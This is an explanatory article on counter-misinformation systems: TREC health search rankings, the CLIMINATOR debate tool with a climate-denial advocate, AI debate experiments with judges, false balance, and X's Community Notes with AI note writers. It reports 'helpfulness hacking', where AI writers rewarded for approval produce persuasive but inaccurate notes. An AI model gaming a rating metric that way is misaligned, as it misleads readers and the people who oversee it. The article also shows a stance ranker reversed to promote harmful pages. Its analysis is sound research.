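The first was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which answered without reading any pages. It got 43 of the 50 questions right. In six of its seven mistakes, it answered "no" about a treatment that works, which would lead the system to demote accurate pages and promote pages that contradict them. Qwen3-14B showed a similar bias toward rejecting claims on AVeriTeC.

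The second predictor applied the stance model to the 50 most relevant pages and answered "yes" if, on average, they supported the treatment. It got 34 questions right, and most of its mistakes were in the other direction, as it answered "yes" for 12 of the 25 treatments that don't work. This is probably the data-void problem again, since someone who thinks WD-40 is good for arthritis may write a page about it, while doctors who disagree have no reason to bring it up. A publisher with many copies of one article could also swing the average.

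NIST's *Runs*, a list of the 2022 entries, describes one in which a person pasted each question into Google and took 28 seconds on average to decide. That person got 42 right. A slower human entry got 47 right. GPT-4 matched that score after the competition, when the researchers asked it to explain its reasoning before answering.

The table shows how much the source of the answer mattered to the rankings. All the figures are Pradeep and Lin's.

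| System | Source of the answer | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | None | 0.193 | 0.149 | 0.044 |
| Relevance reranker | None | 0.284 | 0.194 | 0.090 |
| Relevance reranker, reworded question | GPT-3 | 0.328 | 0.126 | 0.201 |
| Same, plus Vera's stance score | GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.117 | 0.222 |
| Same, plus Vera's stance score | GPT-3 and the vote | 0.346 | 0.089 | 0.257 |
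| Same, plus Vera's stance score | GPT-4 | 0.353 | 0.089 | 0.264 |
| Same, plus Vera's stance score | Official answers | 0.360 | 0.080 | 0.281 |

GPT-4's answers were nearly as useful as the official ones, and today's models are much stronger, so predicting the answer is no longer the main obstacle for well-studied treatments. Even with the official answers, the harmful score was 0.080, because the system misjudged some wrong pages and still ranked them high.

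Rewording the question raised the difference by 0.111, while adding Vera's stance score with the same answers raised it by only another 0.021. When an ordinary relevance model is given "WD-40 does not help arthritis" instead of a question, it tends to find pages that agree. A person who types "WD-40 cures arthritis" will probably also get pages that agree, but those pages will be wrong. The "engineered famine" searches showed a similar effect.

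### The same system with the answers reversed

The Waterloo team also entered versions of its system that were identical except that GPT-3's answers were reversed, so most of them were wrong. In the official 2022 results, one version of the system scored 0.341 for helpful pages and 0.117 for harmful ones. With the answers reversed, it scored 0.148 for helpful pages and 0.287 for harmful ones.

This is the closest the research comes to testing Shi and colleagues' warning about malicious uses. A system made to favour pages contradicting the right answer scored nearly twice as high for harmful pages as the same team's keyword search, which scored 0.149. The averages cover only 37 questions, and GPT-3 had been wrong about some of them, so reversing its answers occasionally produced the right one. A system given the wrong answer every time would probably do more harm.

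Reversing the answers took no hacking or retraining. Vera works very well as a safeguard when someone enters the right answers, but anyone who can change them can use it to promote misinformation. The instruction to GPT-4o to use only accurate claims has the same weakness.

One task in the 2020 competition required teams to find every page that contradicted the official answer to questions such as "Can ibuprofen worsen COVID-19?" (TREC, 2020). Pages that repeated the false claim to debunk it did not count. The task was in effect counter-argument retrieval against accurate claims, and teams scored higher for finding more misinformation.

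A legitimate use for such a system is to find harmful pages and rank them lower. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) reorders the top 200 results using a reversed misinformation score, which moves harmful pages towards the end. A propagandist could use the original score to rank misinformation first.

### From ranking pages to writing answers

The track ended in 2022, but researchers still use its ideas. *Generating Effective Health-Related Queries for Promoting Reliable Search Results* describes a method that changes only the query, so it suits people who cannot alter the search engine they use. A language model writes a description of what a good result would contain, then uses it to produce alternative queries that find more helpful pages and fewer harmful ones. The method builds on the sensitivity to wording that helped Vera.

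*Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG by Prioritizing Topical Relevance* (2025) extends the same concern to retrieval-augmented generation by ranking health documents by factual accuracy as well as topic. Ranking matters even more here than on a results page, because someone who reads a single generated paragraph instead of a list of links may never learn that the sources disagreed.

The health-misinformation system by Anik and colleagues selects and reconciles evidence out of sight. It scores web evidence for accuracy and appears, from its description, to keep a set of pages whose average score is above 0.65 out of 1. If so, the set can include a wrong page when the other pages score high enough. The model that summarises the evidence also resolves any conflicts between web pages and official texts.

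That is reasonable when a page selling a miracle cure contradicts the World Health Organization, but less so when the official text is old and the web page reports a new trial. Anik and colleagues describe the official texts as reliable but slow to reflect new developments, and web evidence as quick but sometimes poorly checked. Their summarising model selects which source to follow in each case, and the reader sees only the result.

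### When the official answer is wrong

The track depends on someone deciding the right answer to each question beforehand. Under the 2020 rules, the official answer is the topic writer's best understanding of the medical consensus when the question was written, and teams must follow it "even if you know current medical or other evidence suggests otherwise". This is sensible in a competition, because every team needs the same target, but a search engine that followed the same rule would keep demoting correct pages after the evidence had changed.

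The advice on face masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic shows how this could go wrong. Lange and Lechterman, in *Combating disinformation with AI* (2021), recall that many experts at first rejected calls for masks and warned about contaminated surfaces, then retreated from both positions. If a search engine had used Vera in those first weeks, with "no" as the answer to "Can face masks help prevent COVID-19?", it would have promoted pages dismissing masks and pushed down pages arguing for them. Wearing masks turned out to be the better advice, so on that question the search engine would have behaved like the reversed system.

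It might also have slowed the correction, because scientists and officials use search engines too and can't weigh an argument they never find. According to the University of Waterloo's announcement of the project, *Creating new search systems to limit COVID-19 misinformation*, the system relies on World Health Organization data and other verified information for "ranking, promoting and sometimes even excluding online articles". Exclusion is the riskiest of the three when the official position is about to change.

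The philosophers Lange and Lechterman compare three definitions of disinformation. One requires an intention to cause harm. Another requires the misleading information to harm someone, or risk harming them, for another's benefit. The third, which they consider the most accurate, requires either harmful intent or actual or likely harm. All three require the information to be misleading, so a page that argued for masks in March 2020 meets none of them. An honest blogger who recommends ice for burns has no harmful intent, so the advice doesn't meet the first definition, and it may not meet the second because the blogger may gain nothing from it.

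The track uses a simpler test, which treats any page that contradicts the official answer as harmful. This is practical because nobody has to guess the author's motives or predict the damage. Lange and Lechterman accept that intent matters less when the response is to correct the record rather than punish anyone. But the test has no protection against a wrong official answer. Lange and Lechterman say that missing data, disagreement between experts and fast-changing evidence make a wrong answer more likely, and all three were present at once during the pandemic.

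### Settled questions, labels and published criteria

The best reply to this objection is to demote pages only on settled questions. Few people would defend ranking an advertisement for a useless arthritis cure as highly as a medical guide just because experts once changed their minds about masks. Doctors have long treated burns, but in March 2020 nobody had studied COVID-19 for more than a few months. The track's results mostly concern settled questions, so they support demoting harmful pages on those questions but give little guidance on open ones.

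Someone still has to decide which questions are settled. Checking whether a language model gives consistent answers is a poor test, because a model can be consistently wrong. When Pradeep and Lin asked each question five times, the answers always agreed, although GPT-3 was wrong about seven questions and GPT-4 about three. Disagreement between a model's memory and the pages it retrieves might be a better sign of doubt, since the two predictors made opposite kinds of mistakes. For a treatment that depends on new research, a person with medical training should make the decision and set a date to review it.

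Limiting demotion to settled questions leaves readers unprotected against new claims, which are the most likely to fall into a data void. Labels can help with these claims. Early in the pandemic, for example, some people suspected that ibuprofen made COVID-19 worse. Under the 2020 rules, a later search should either leave out the articles that raised the alarm or label them as potentially misleading. With a label, readers can still find the article and learn why people were worried, and a mistaken label is easier to notice than a missing page.

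Labels also have drawbacks. During the pandemic, Facebook automatically put one on every post that mentioned vaccines, with a link to official information. Lange and Lechterman point out that this avoided difficult judgments but also cast doubt on accurate posts. They suggest that Twitter's labels during the 2020 US election may have strengthened belief among users who thought the company was biased against their side. They call much of their discussion of such risks speculative. A specific label, such as "Published in March 2020, before most of the research on this question", would probably do less damage than a general warning because readers can check it.

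The operator should also publish the criteria. The TREC organisers did this unusually well. For each question, anyone can see the official answer, the page that supports it and the instructions for judging credibility, so a doctor who disagrees with the answer about ice knows what to dispute. A commercial search engine would find this harder, because publishers would study the credibility rules and alter bad pages to satisfy them. It could still publish the answers and their sources without revealing the full ranking formula, since knowing that the official answer is "no" would do little to help the publisher of a false page.

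## Staged debates that include a contrarian side

Demoting a contrarian text also hides any valid point it makes. Another safeguard is to retrieve the text, have someone answer it, and let a judge openly decide between the two sides. The climate fact-checking tool CLIMINATOR uses language models for every role, while other researchers have used human judges.

### How CLIMINATOR works

Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models*, describe a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It checks a claim in four steps:

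1. **Splitting.** A model breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. **Advocates.** Four advocates each search their own collection of climate texts and give a verdict with references. One uses the reports of the IPCC, the UN body that reviews climate research, and another uses publications of the World Meteorological Organization. The other two search large collections of scientific abstracts, one of them limited to the work of 1,000 influential climate scientists.
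3. **Mediation.** Another model, the mediator, compares the verdicts and combines them if they agree.
4. **Debate.** If the verdicts conflict, the mediator questions the advocates and asks them to reconsider in the light of each other's answers.

The main test used 170 claims that climate scientists had rated for the website Climate Feedback. The researchers merged the site's twelve ratings into "correct" and "incorrect", and CLIMINATOR matched the scientists on 97.1% of the claims. With seven categories, it matched them on only 62.9%. Some mismatches were minor. For example, the site rated a claim that the Amazon was near a tipping point as "imprecise", which counts as incorrect, while CLIMINATOR called it "mostly accurate".

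The four advocates in this test did not debate because they all relied on mainstream climate science and never disagreed enough for the mediator to ask for a second round.

### An advocate for climate denial

Leippold and colleagues added an advocate to provoke disagreement. It drew on two reports from the NIPCC, a group that imitates the IPCC's name and disputes its findings. The Heartland Institute, an American organisation known for promoting climate denial, distributes the reports. The researchers prompted the new advocate to take the position of a climate denier. They tested it alongside the four scientific advocates and then against the IPCC advocate alone.

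The last two columns of the table can be worked out from the published accuracy figures and verdict counts.

| Version | Claims needing a second round | Final accuracy | True claims upheld (of 14) | False claims rejected (of 156) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four scientific advocates | 0 | 97.1% | 12 | 153 |
| Four scientific advocates and the contrarian | 25 | 95.3% | 11 | 151 |
| IPCC advocate and the contrarian | 64 | 95.3% | 10 | 152 |
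| Contrarian alone | – | 31.2% | 2 | 51 |
| Answering "false" every time | – | 91.8% | 0 | 156 |

Adding the contrarian made the final verdicts slightly worse in this test. They agreed with the scientists on 162 of the 170 claims in both versions, three fewer than without it. In Springer Nature Communities' *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate*, the developers say they included a contrarian to make the tool more robust.

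A program that rejected every claim would score 91.8%, so the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. A better test of whether a contrarian can discredit accurate claims is how many of the 14 true claims were accepted. That number fell from 12 to 11 and then to 10, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

The first round of the one-against-one version was more worrying. The published figures imply that the mediator had by then rejected 96 of the 156 false claims but upheld only 3 of the 14 true ones. It left most of the other true claims open for further questions, so a single contrarian was enough to delay agreement on them. A system that stopped after one round would have left readers in doubt about those claims.

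The debate format helped with a claim that mixed truth and falsehood. An NIPCC report states that droughts have not become more frequent or intense, and that rising carbon dioxide helps plants use water more efficiently. CLIMINATOR rated the part about droughts incorrect and the part about plants mostly accurate. Its output also noted that the benefit to plants does not fully make up for worse droughts. Checking each statement separately would have missed this last point, and without it the true half of the claim could mislead a reader.

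### Why the consensus won

Outnumbering the contrarian seems to have had little effect on the outcome. The mediator needed a second round for 25 claims when the contrarian faced four opponents and for 64 when it faced one, but both versions finished with the same accuracy. The mediator's prompt prohibited settling disagreements by majority vote.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies how many of three debating models receive a false passage, and compares each debate with the same models answering separately. This design could test the effect of being outnumbered more directly.

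The mediator's training probably mattered more. Its usual prompt describes it as an authoritative climate scientist and tells it to trust the IPCC more than some other sources. For the contrarian test, Leippold and colleagues removed both instructions and told it to use only what the advocates supplied. But the mediator could still draw on its training, and GPT-4 with no retrieved texts gave the right verdict on 94.1% of the claims. Its training data may have included some of Climate Feedback's verdicts, since the site publishes them online.

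The contrarian was also a weak opponent. When the researchers gave it 81 claims from the NIPCC's own summaries, it rated none correct, four mostly accurate, and 58 as lacking enough information to judge. Leippold and colleagues think this shows how unsound climate scepticism is. But a determined human advocate could easily have used a report to defend its own summary, so a simpler explanation is that the search failed to find the right passages, or that GPT-4 argued weakly because its prompt described climate denial as "pseudoscientific".

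A mediator that resists climate denial may not resist denial on other subjects. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested how three small open models respond when a user expresses doubt about settled science. Llama 3.1 8B stated the consensus on climate more firmly to sceptical users than to neutral ones, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker. Cheon measured firmness mainly by counting assertive phrases, and larger models may behave differently. Even so, a developer should test a mediator on each subject it will judge.

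### People as judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

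Each judge first rated a claim as true or false. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either before giving a final answer. The comparison condition used a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the true answer about half the time and the false one otherwise. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
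|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics, a difference too small to be statistically significant. But debates improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Debate's advantage looks larger for mainstream judges because the single adviser made them less accurate.

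After the debates, judges still gave the wrong answer 30% of the time. About 13% of the mainstream judgments that started out right ended up wrong, and judges who were very confident in a wrong answer corrected it only a third of the time.

The pool of judges also differed between the two conditions. The researchers chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well in the earlier single-adviser sessions. Better and more practised judges may therefore account for some of debate's advantage.

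*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that assigned each person to a single debate. The topics were unfamiliar ones in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser had no clear effect. This supports the earlier result, but accuracy after the debates was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers.

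AI judges were less consistent. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges on COVID-19 claims, and used only AI judges on climate claims. They found that GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on which side spoke first.

A staged debate can also reach the wrong conclusion and still convince its audience. In an experiment on people, *Beyond Detection* (2025) compares AI debate transcripts with expert fact-checks. It reports cases in which the system misjudged a claim but persuaded users anyway.

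### A debate or a plain correction

The single-adviser sessions also show when a debate is worth holding. Combining Rahman and colleagues' figures for each type of session gives these final accuracies:

| What the judge heard | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| An adviser arguing for the true answer | 84% |
| A debate | 70% |
| An adviser arguing for the false answer | 37% |

People were most accurate when they heard only the truth. Adding a contrarian makes them less accurate when the adviser is right, but more accurate when the adviser is wrong.

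On these figures, a single adviser would do better than a debate if it were right more than about 70% of the time. The threshold is rough, because the judges differed between conditions and did not know how reliable their adviser was. But a competent fact-checker is right far more often than that, so someone who asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism would probably learn more from a good fact-check than from a debate. A debate makes more sense for a new or disputed claim, when nobody yet knows whom to trust.

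### False balance in the news

Giving a contrarian equal time can create false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. The best-known study of it is by Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*. They drew a random sample of 636 news articles about global warming from four leading US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming:

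- 53% gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the view that natural changes alone explained the warming.
- 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which the researchers consider closest to the science.
- 6% emphasised doubt about the human contribution.
- 6% presented only the human contribution.

The reporters were following the professional rule of balance, which works well for political disputes. Boykoff and Boykoff quote earlier scholars who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks", because most journalists have neither the time nor the expertise to check a scientific claim. A counter-argument retrieval system makes the same substitution when it looks for an opposing text without checking whether that text is right.

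The study measured what newspapers printed but did not survey readers' beliefs. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites 2020 research by Barrera and colleagues that found false statements can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies them. According to Cheon, researchers have long warned that two-sided coverage of a settled question makes the public underestimate how much scientists agree.

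These findings seem to conflict with the debate experiments, in which hearing both sides made people more accurate. One likely reason is that the AI debaters had to answer each other and judges could press them on weak points, whereas a newspaper article may just quote both sides. The debate experiments also measured something different, which was accuracy on single claims. They would not detect whether a judge who correctly decided that a claim about masks is true still had the impression that experts are evenly divided.

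### Viewpoint diversity in search results

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and elsewhere, worry about the opposite problem of search results that show only one side. *This Is Not What We Ordered* describes the search engine manipulation effect, in which people tend to adopt the viewpoint that the ranking favours. Someone who searches for smoking bans and finds ten articles against them may come to oppose a ban without seeing the case for one.

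To detect such pages, Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, used existing measures of whether rankings treat groups fairly. Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, proposed their own measure, based on each result's stance and the kind of reasoning behind it. Ten articles that oppose a ban for the same reason therefore count as less diverse than ten that oppose it for a mix of reasons, such as health, cost and freedom. They found considerable bias in real search results.

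*Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results* (2023) measures how far a page of results is from an ideal mix of viewpoints, which someone has to define in advance. An even split is a sensible ideal for smoking bans, but for the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, it would fill half the page with false articles, and a search engine would score worse for leaving them out. The measure does not require an even split, so an operator could define a different ideal for a settled question.

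### Settled questions and the weight of evidence

People can worry about false balance and still support diverse viewpoints. The two conflict only when someone misjudges or misrepresents whether a question is settled.

A single topic usually raises both questions of fact and questions about what to do. Boykoff and Boykoff also coded how newspapers covered proposals for action on climate change, and compared that coverage with what they took to be a scientific consensus for immediate, mandatory measures. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, objects that this confuses what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The objection is fair, because scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but choosing between a tax and a ban also depends on values. The objection doesn't affect the 53% figure, which concerns only the causes of warming.

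CLIMINATOR first splits a claim into parts, and a search engine could handle such topics the same way. It could show a range of opinions on a carbon tax and state plainly on the same page that humans are warming the climate.

Readers also need to see how strong the evidence is on each side. The debates gave both sides the same number of turns, and the judges could not open the sources the debaters cited. CLIMINATOR's advocates had to rate the evidence and the agreement among sources as high, medium or low, and a developer could show readers a similar rating. For the MMR vaccine, a more specific note such as "Large studies found no link with autism" would be better still. Putting that note above the contrarian's argument would let readers learn what the contrarian believes without thinking the two sides are equally supported.

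### Stronger contrarians and missing replies

In both CLIMINATOR and the COVID-19 debates, the better sources supported the accurate side. CLIMINATOR's contrarian had two reports, while its opponents could search hundreds of thousands of scientific abstracts. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters a pool of both reliable sources and misinformation to quote from. Reliable sources supporting the true answer were plentiful, but the researchers often needed targeted searches to find misinformation supporting the false one. In a data void, the contrarian would have many pages to cite and its opponent almost none, and the experiments can't show who would win that debate.

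Both projects also fail to show what happens when the contrarian is right, because they treat the experts' verdict as the correct answer. A mediator would lose marks for siding with a justified dissenter, such as someone arguing for face masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

Outside an experiment, a reader may also see only the contrarian's opening statement, either because they stop reading there or because someone posts a screenshot of it without the reply. The closest evidence comes from the 140 sessions in which a judge began with the right answer and then heard only an adviser arguing for the wrong one. About half of those judges changed their minds. A developer could lower this risk by writing each objection and its answer as a single passage, so that anyone who wanted to copy only the objection would have to remove the answer deliberately.

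## Community Notes: rebuttals ranked by people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, puts the reply directly under the post it answers. Users who sign up as contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. According to X, the public sees a note only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. The programme began as a pilot in January 2021, when X was still called Twitter. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

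Community Notes retrieves counter-arguments from a tiny corpus, the notes that contributors have proposed for one post. The ranking depends on contributors' ratings, and nobody at X rules on whether a note is true. By contrast, TREC scored its health searches against official answers, and fact-check matchers return the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

### The ranking model

Contributors rate a note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. If X simply averaged these ratings, the larger political camp would choose the notes. X uses bridging-based ranking instead, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Its core model predicts each rating as

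r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the terms:

- **r̂_un** is the rating that the model predicts rater u will give note n.
- **μ** is a global mean, which reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful.
- **i_u** is the rater term. It is positive for a generous rater and negative for a strict one.
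- **i_n** is the note term, the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain. X uses it as the note's score.
- **f_u** and **f_n** are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The model estimates all these values by finding the ones that most closely reproduce past ratings. Nobody labels contributors as left-wing or right-wing, but in practice the viewpoint factor corresponds well to political leaning. Fitting also penalises large values, and Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, points out that the penalty is five times as heavy on the note term as on the viewpoint factors. When a shared viewpoint could explain why people like a note, the model therefore tends to attribute their ratings to the viewpoint rather than the note.

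To appear under a post, a note must currently have an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass further checks. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks after it is written.

For an invented example, suppose that 80 left-leaning contributors (f_u = −1) and 20 right-leaning ones (f_u = 1) rate two notes. To keep the arithmetic short, μ is 0.2, every i_u is 0, and there are no penalties. All the left-leaning contributors rate note A helpful and all the right-leaning ones rate it unhelpful, so the model has to satisfy

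left: 1 = 0.2 + i_n − f_n
right: 0 = 0.2 + i_n + f_n

Adding the two lines gives i_n = 0.3, and subtracting them gives f_n = −0.5. In each group, 70% call Note B helpful.

| Note | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Simple average | i_n | f_n | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.5 | No |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

Note A ranks first by simple average but not by the model's score. In this example, that score is the midpoint between the two groups' average ratings, minus 0.2, so one group being four times as large doesn't affect it.

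### Notes with too few ratings

The penalty on the note term also makes the number of ratings matter. Laprevotte shows that a note with k ratings scores

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

where r̄ is the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting the other terms. The effect is the same as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. With 100 ratings, note B would score 0.46 and still appear. With ten equally favourable ratings, it would score 0.26 and stay hidden, and it would need 36 to reach 0.40.

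This stops a handful of friends from getting a note published, but it also hides many good notes. Only about 9% of notes appear. According to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, 88% are stuck in "Needs More Ratings", a share that has hardly changed in three years.

Laprevotte looked at 529,847 of these undecided notes that met every condition in the core model except the score. About a third would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings as good as the ones they already had, but 44% of the older notes in that third received no further ratings from qualified contributors after the first day. A note may therefore stay hidden because too few people rated it, so the lack of a visible note doesn't show that anyone checked the post and found it accurate.

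Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on both sides, as those of several notes that X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945, and a sample of raters graded them about as highly as the notes that only X's system showed. The rule missed about a quarter of the notes X had shown, so it would work better as an addition to X's system than as a replacement.

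### AI note writers

X has accepted notes from AI programs since September 2025. X's own staff run the largest, the Community Writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe in detail. It works in five steps:

1. **Finding posts.** Users can request a note on a post or ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. X sorts these posts into four overlapping lists by how strong the demand is. The shortest has about 430 posts a day and the longest about 24,000. AI writers begin with the shortest and earn access to the others.
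2. **Choosing posts.** A model predicts which posts will end up with a note that contributors rate helpful.
3. **Research and drafting.** Two versions of Grok search the web and X for evidence and write drafts. They can decline if the post needs no note or the sources are too weak. One version also receives sources that users have suggested.
4. **Filtering.** Further models throw out drafts that contributors would probably not approve. One of them compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages, to check, for example, that a photo really comes from where the note says.
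5. **Deletion.** The program checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000. Contributors rated about 3,600 of them helpful.

AI writers took over much of the note-writing within months. Indicator, a news site, put their share of helpful notes at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. In May, Indicator counted eight AI accounts that had written half of all visible notes. The Community Writer alone wrote 52% of helpful notes in June and, by DiResta's count, 55% in September.

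The program is also fast. When another writer also proposed a note on a post, the program's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes later deleted. But a typical post was already three hours old when it reached even the longest list, and the note then had to wait for ratings.

Only people can rate notes, so contributors still decide which ones appear, but they have less say over which notes are written. Of the posts that had a helpful note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human. DiResta argues that X created Community Notes to give up the power to decide what counts as misinformation and has now taken much of it back. Contributors share the writing of collaborative notes, which were introduced in February 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how Grok drafts these notes and contributors suggest improvements.

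Outside developers have a harder time finding evidence. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that state and local government sites often block automated visitors. An election official may have posted an explanation of a suspicious-looking video on Facebook, but DiResta's program can't read it until a journalist repeats it elsewhere. For the first hours of a rumour, the program faces a data void even though the answer is public.

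### How contributors rate AI notes

Comparisons of AI and human notes give conflicting results. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the American think tank R Street, found that contributors rated 18% of AI notes helpful between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months, and 13% of its notes were rated helpful, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts.

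Timing explains at least part of Li and Bakker's result. Their program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. When a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

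Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes do better across the political spectrum. The average ratings support this, but the advantage is very uneven. In one version of their statistical model, AI notes gained about 0.10 points on a 0-to-1 scale among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The small gain among right-leaning raters matters more because a bridging system requires support from both sides.

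The AI writer used better-known sources than human writers did. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, while human writers cited posts on X more than four times as often as the AI did. A media-rating site gave the AI's sources somewhat higher credibility scores, but it had rated only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human ones.

### Risks named in advance

In *Scaling Human Judgment* (2025), Li and colleagues, several of whom run Community Notes, proposed letting AI programs write notes while humans keep control of the ratings. They named four risks.

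The most serious risk is that AI writers will learn to produce notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. The researchers call this "helpfulness hacking" and warn that a capable model could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. The Community Writer has a strong incentive to do this, since X trained one of its writing models on what contributors had found helpful and gives AI writers with high approval a larger daily quota. The high ratings for the bunking chatbot suggest that approval is a risky target. The Community Writer's source checks help, but a misleading note can cite real pages.

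Another risk is that human writers will lose interest. Indicator describes research showing that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. That decline began before AI writers arrived, but they may make it worse. The proposal also warns that AI notes could converge on one bland, inoffensive style.

The last risk is that contributors will have more notes than they can rate, though there is little sign of this so far. The Community Writer proposed 41% of notes in June but received only 22% of the ratings, partly because it deletes its unsuccessful notes early. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI argue against a note while another defends it, much like the staged debates about COVID-19.

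### Accuracy, sharing and delay

ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) summarises the best-known test of accuracy, which predates the AI writers. Researchers judged 97% of a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources, 44% moderately credible ones and 7% poor ones. The reviewers included a virologist and an infectious-disease doctor, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

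This is an excellent result for a system with no official answers. But contributors have plenty of reliable research on vaccines to cite, and they may do worse on a two-hour-old rumour.

Notes also reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and others in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and one by Chuai and others in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier research that the effect shrinks with delay, with a note attached within 12 hours roughly halving reposts and one attached after 48 hours cutting them by less than 10%.

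The average note appears 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Laprevotte cites research that found about 80% of engagement comes before the note. If a fifth of a post's spread is still to come, a note that halves the remaining spread prevents only a tenth of the total.

### Notes under accurate posts

Contributors can write a note on any post, including an accurate one, and some of these notes are useful. *Request a Note* (2025) shows that X's form for writing notes lists several reasons a post may be misleading, including missing context, outdated information and jokes that people might take seriously. In an example from *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the Biden White House posted that the country had gained 750,000 manufacturing jobs under Biden. A contributor added in a note that this was true compared with 2021, but that the gain was only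 150,000 compared with 2020.

Checking only the claim would have missed this, so notes can be a good answer to paltering. But people can also palter in notes, for example by responding to a summary of NIST's findings only with the fact that burning jet fuel can't melt steel.

*Fact-check?* (2026) examines displayed notes on posts whose central claim a fact-checker had judged accurate, so the ranking does let some notes on such posts through. The study sorts these notes by what they object to, such as a minor detail, missing context, a misleading implication or the central claim itself. Community Notes works against the truth only when a note wrongly denies the central claim. The White House note belongs with those about missing context.

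Reviewers found something wrong with only about 3% of the vaccine notes. A note that calls an accurate vaccine post false would itself be inaccurate, so this figure suggests that such wrongful denials are rare on that subject, though the sample can't rule out misleading notes made of true statements.

Unnecessary notes are more common. Li and Bakker's program skipped 29% of the posts it received because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, even though users had flagged them all. Even so, when contributors were less than fully satisfied with a note, they marked the AI's as not needed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes on the same posts. The program often corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims.

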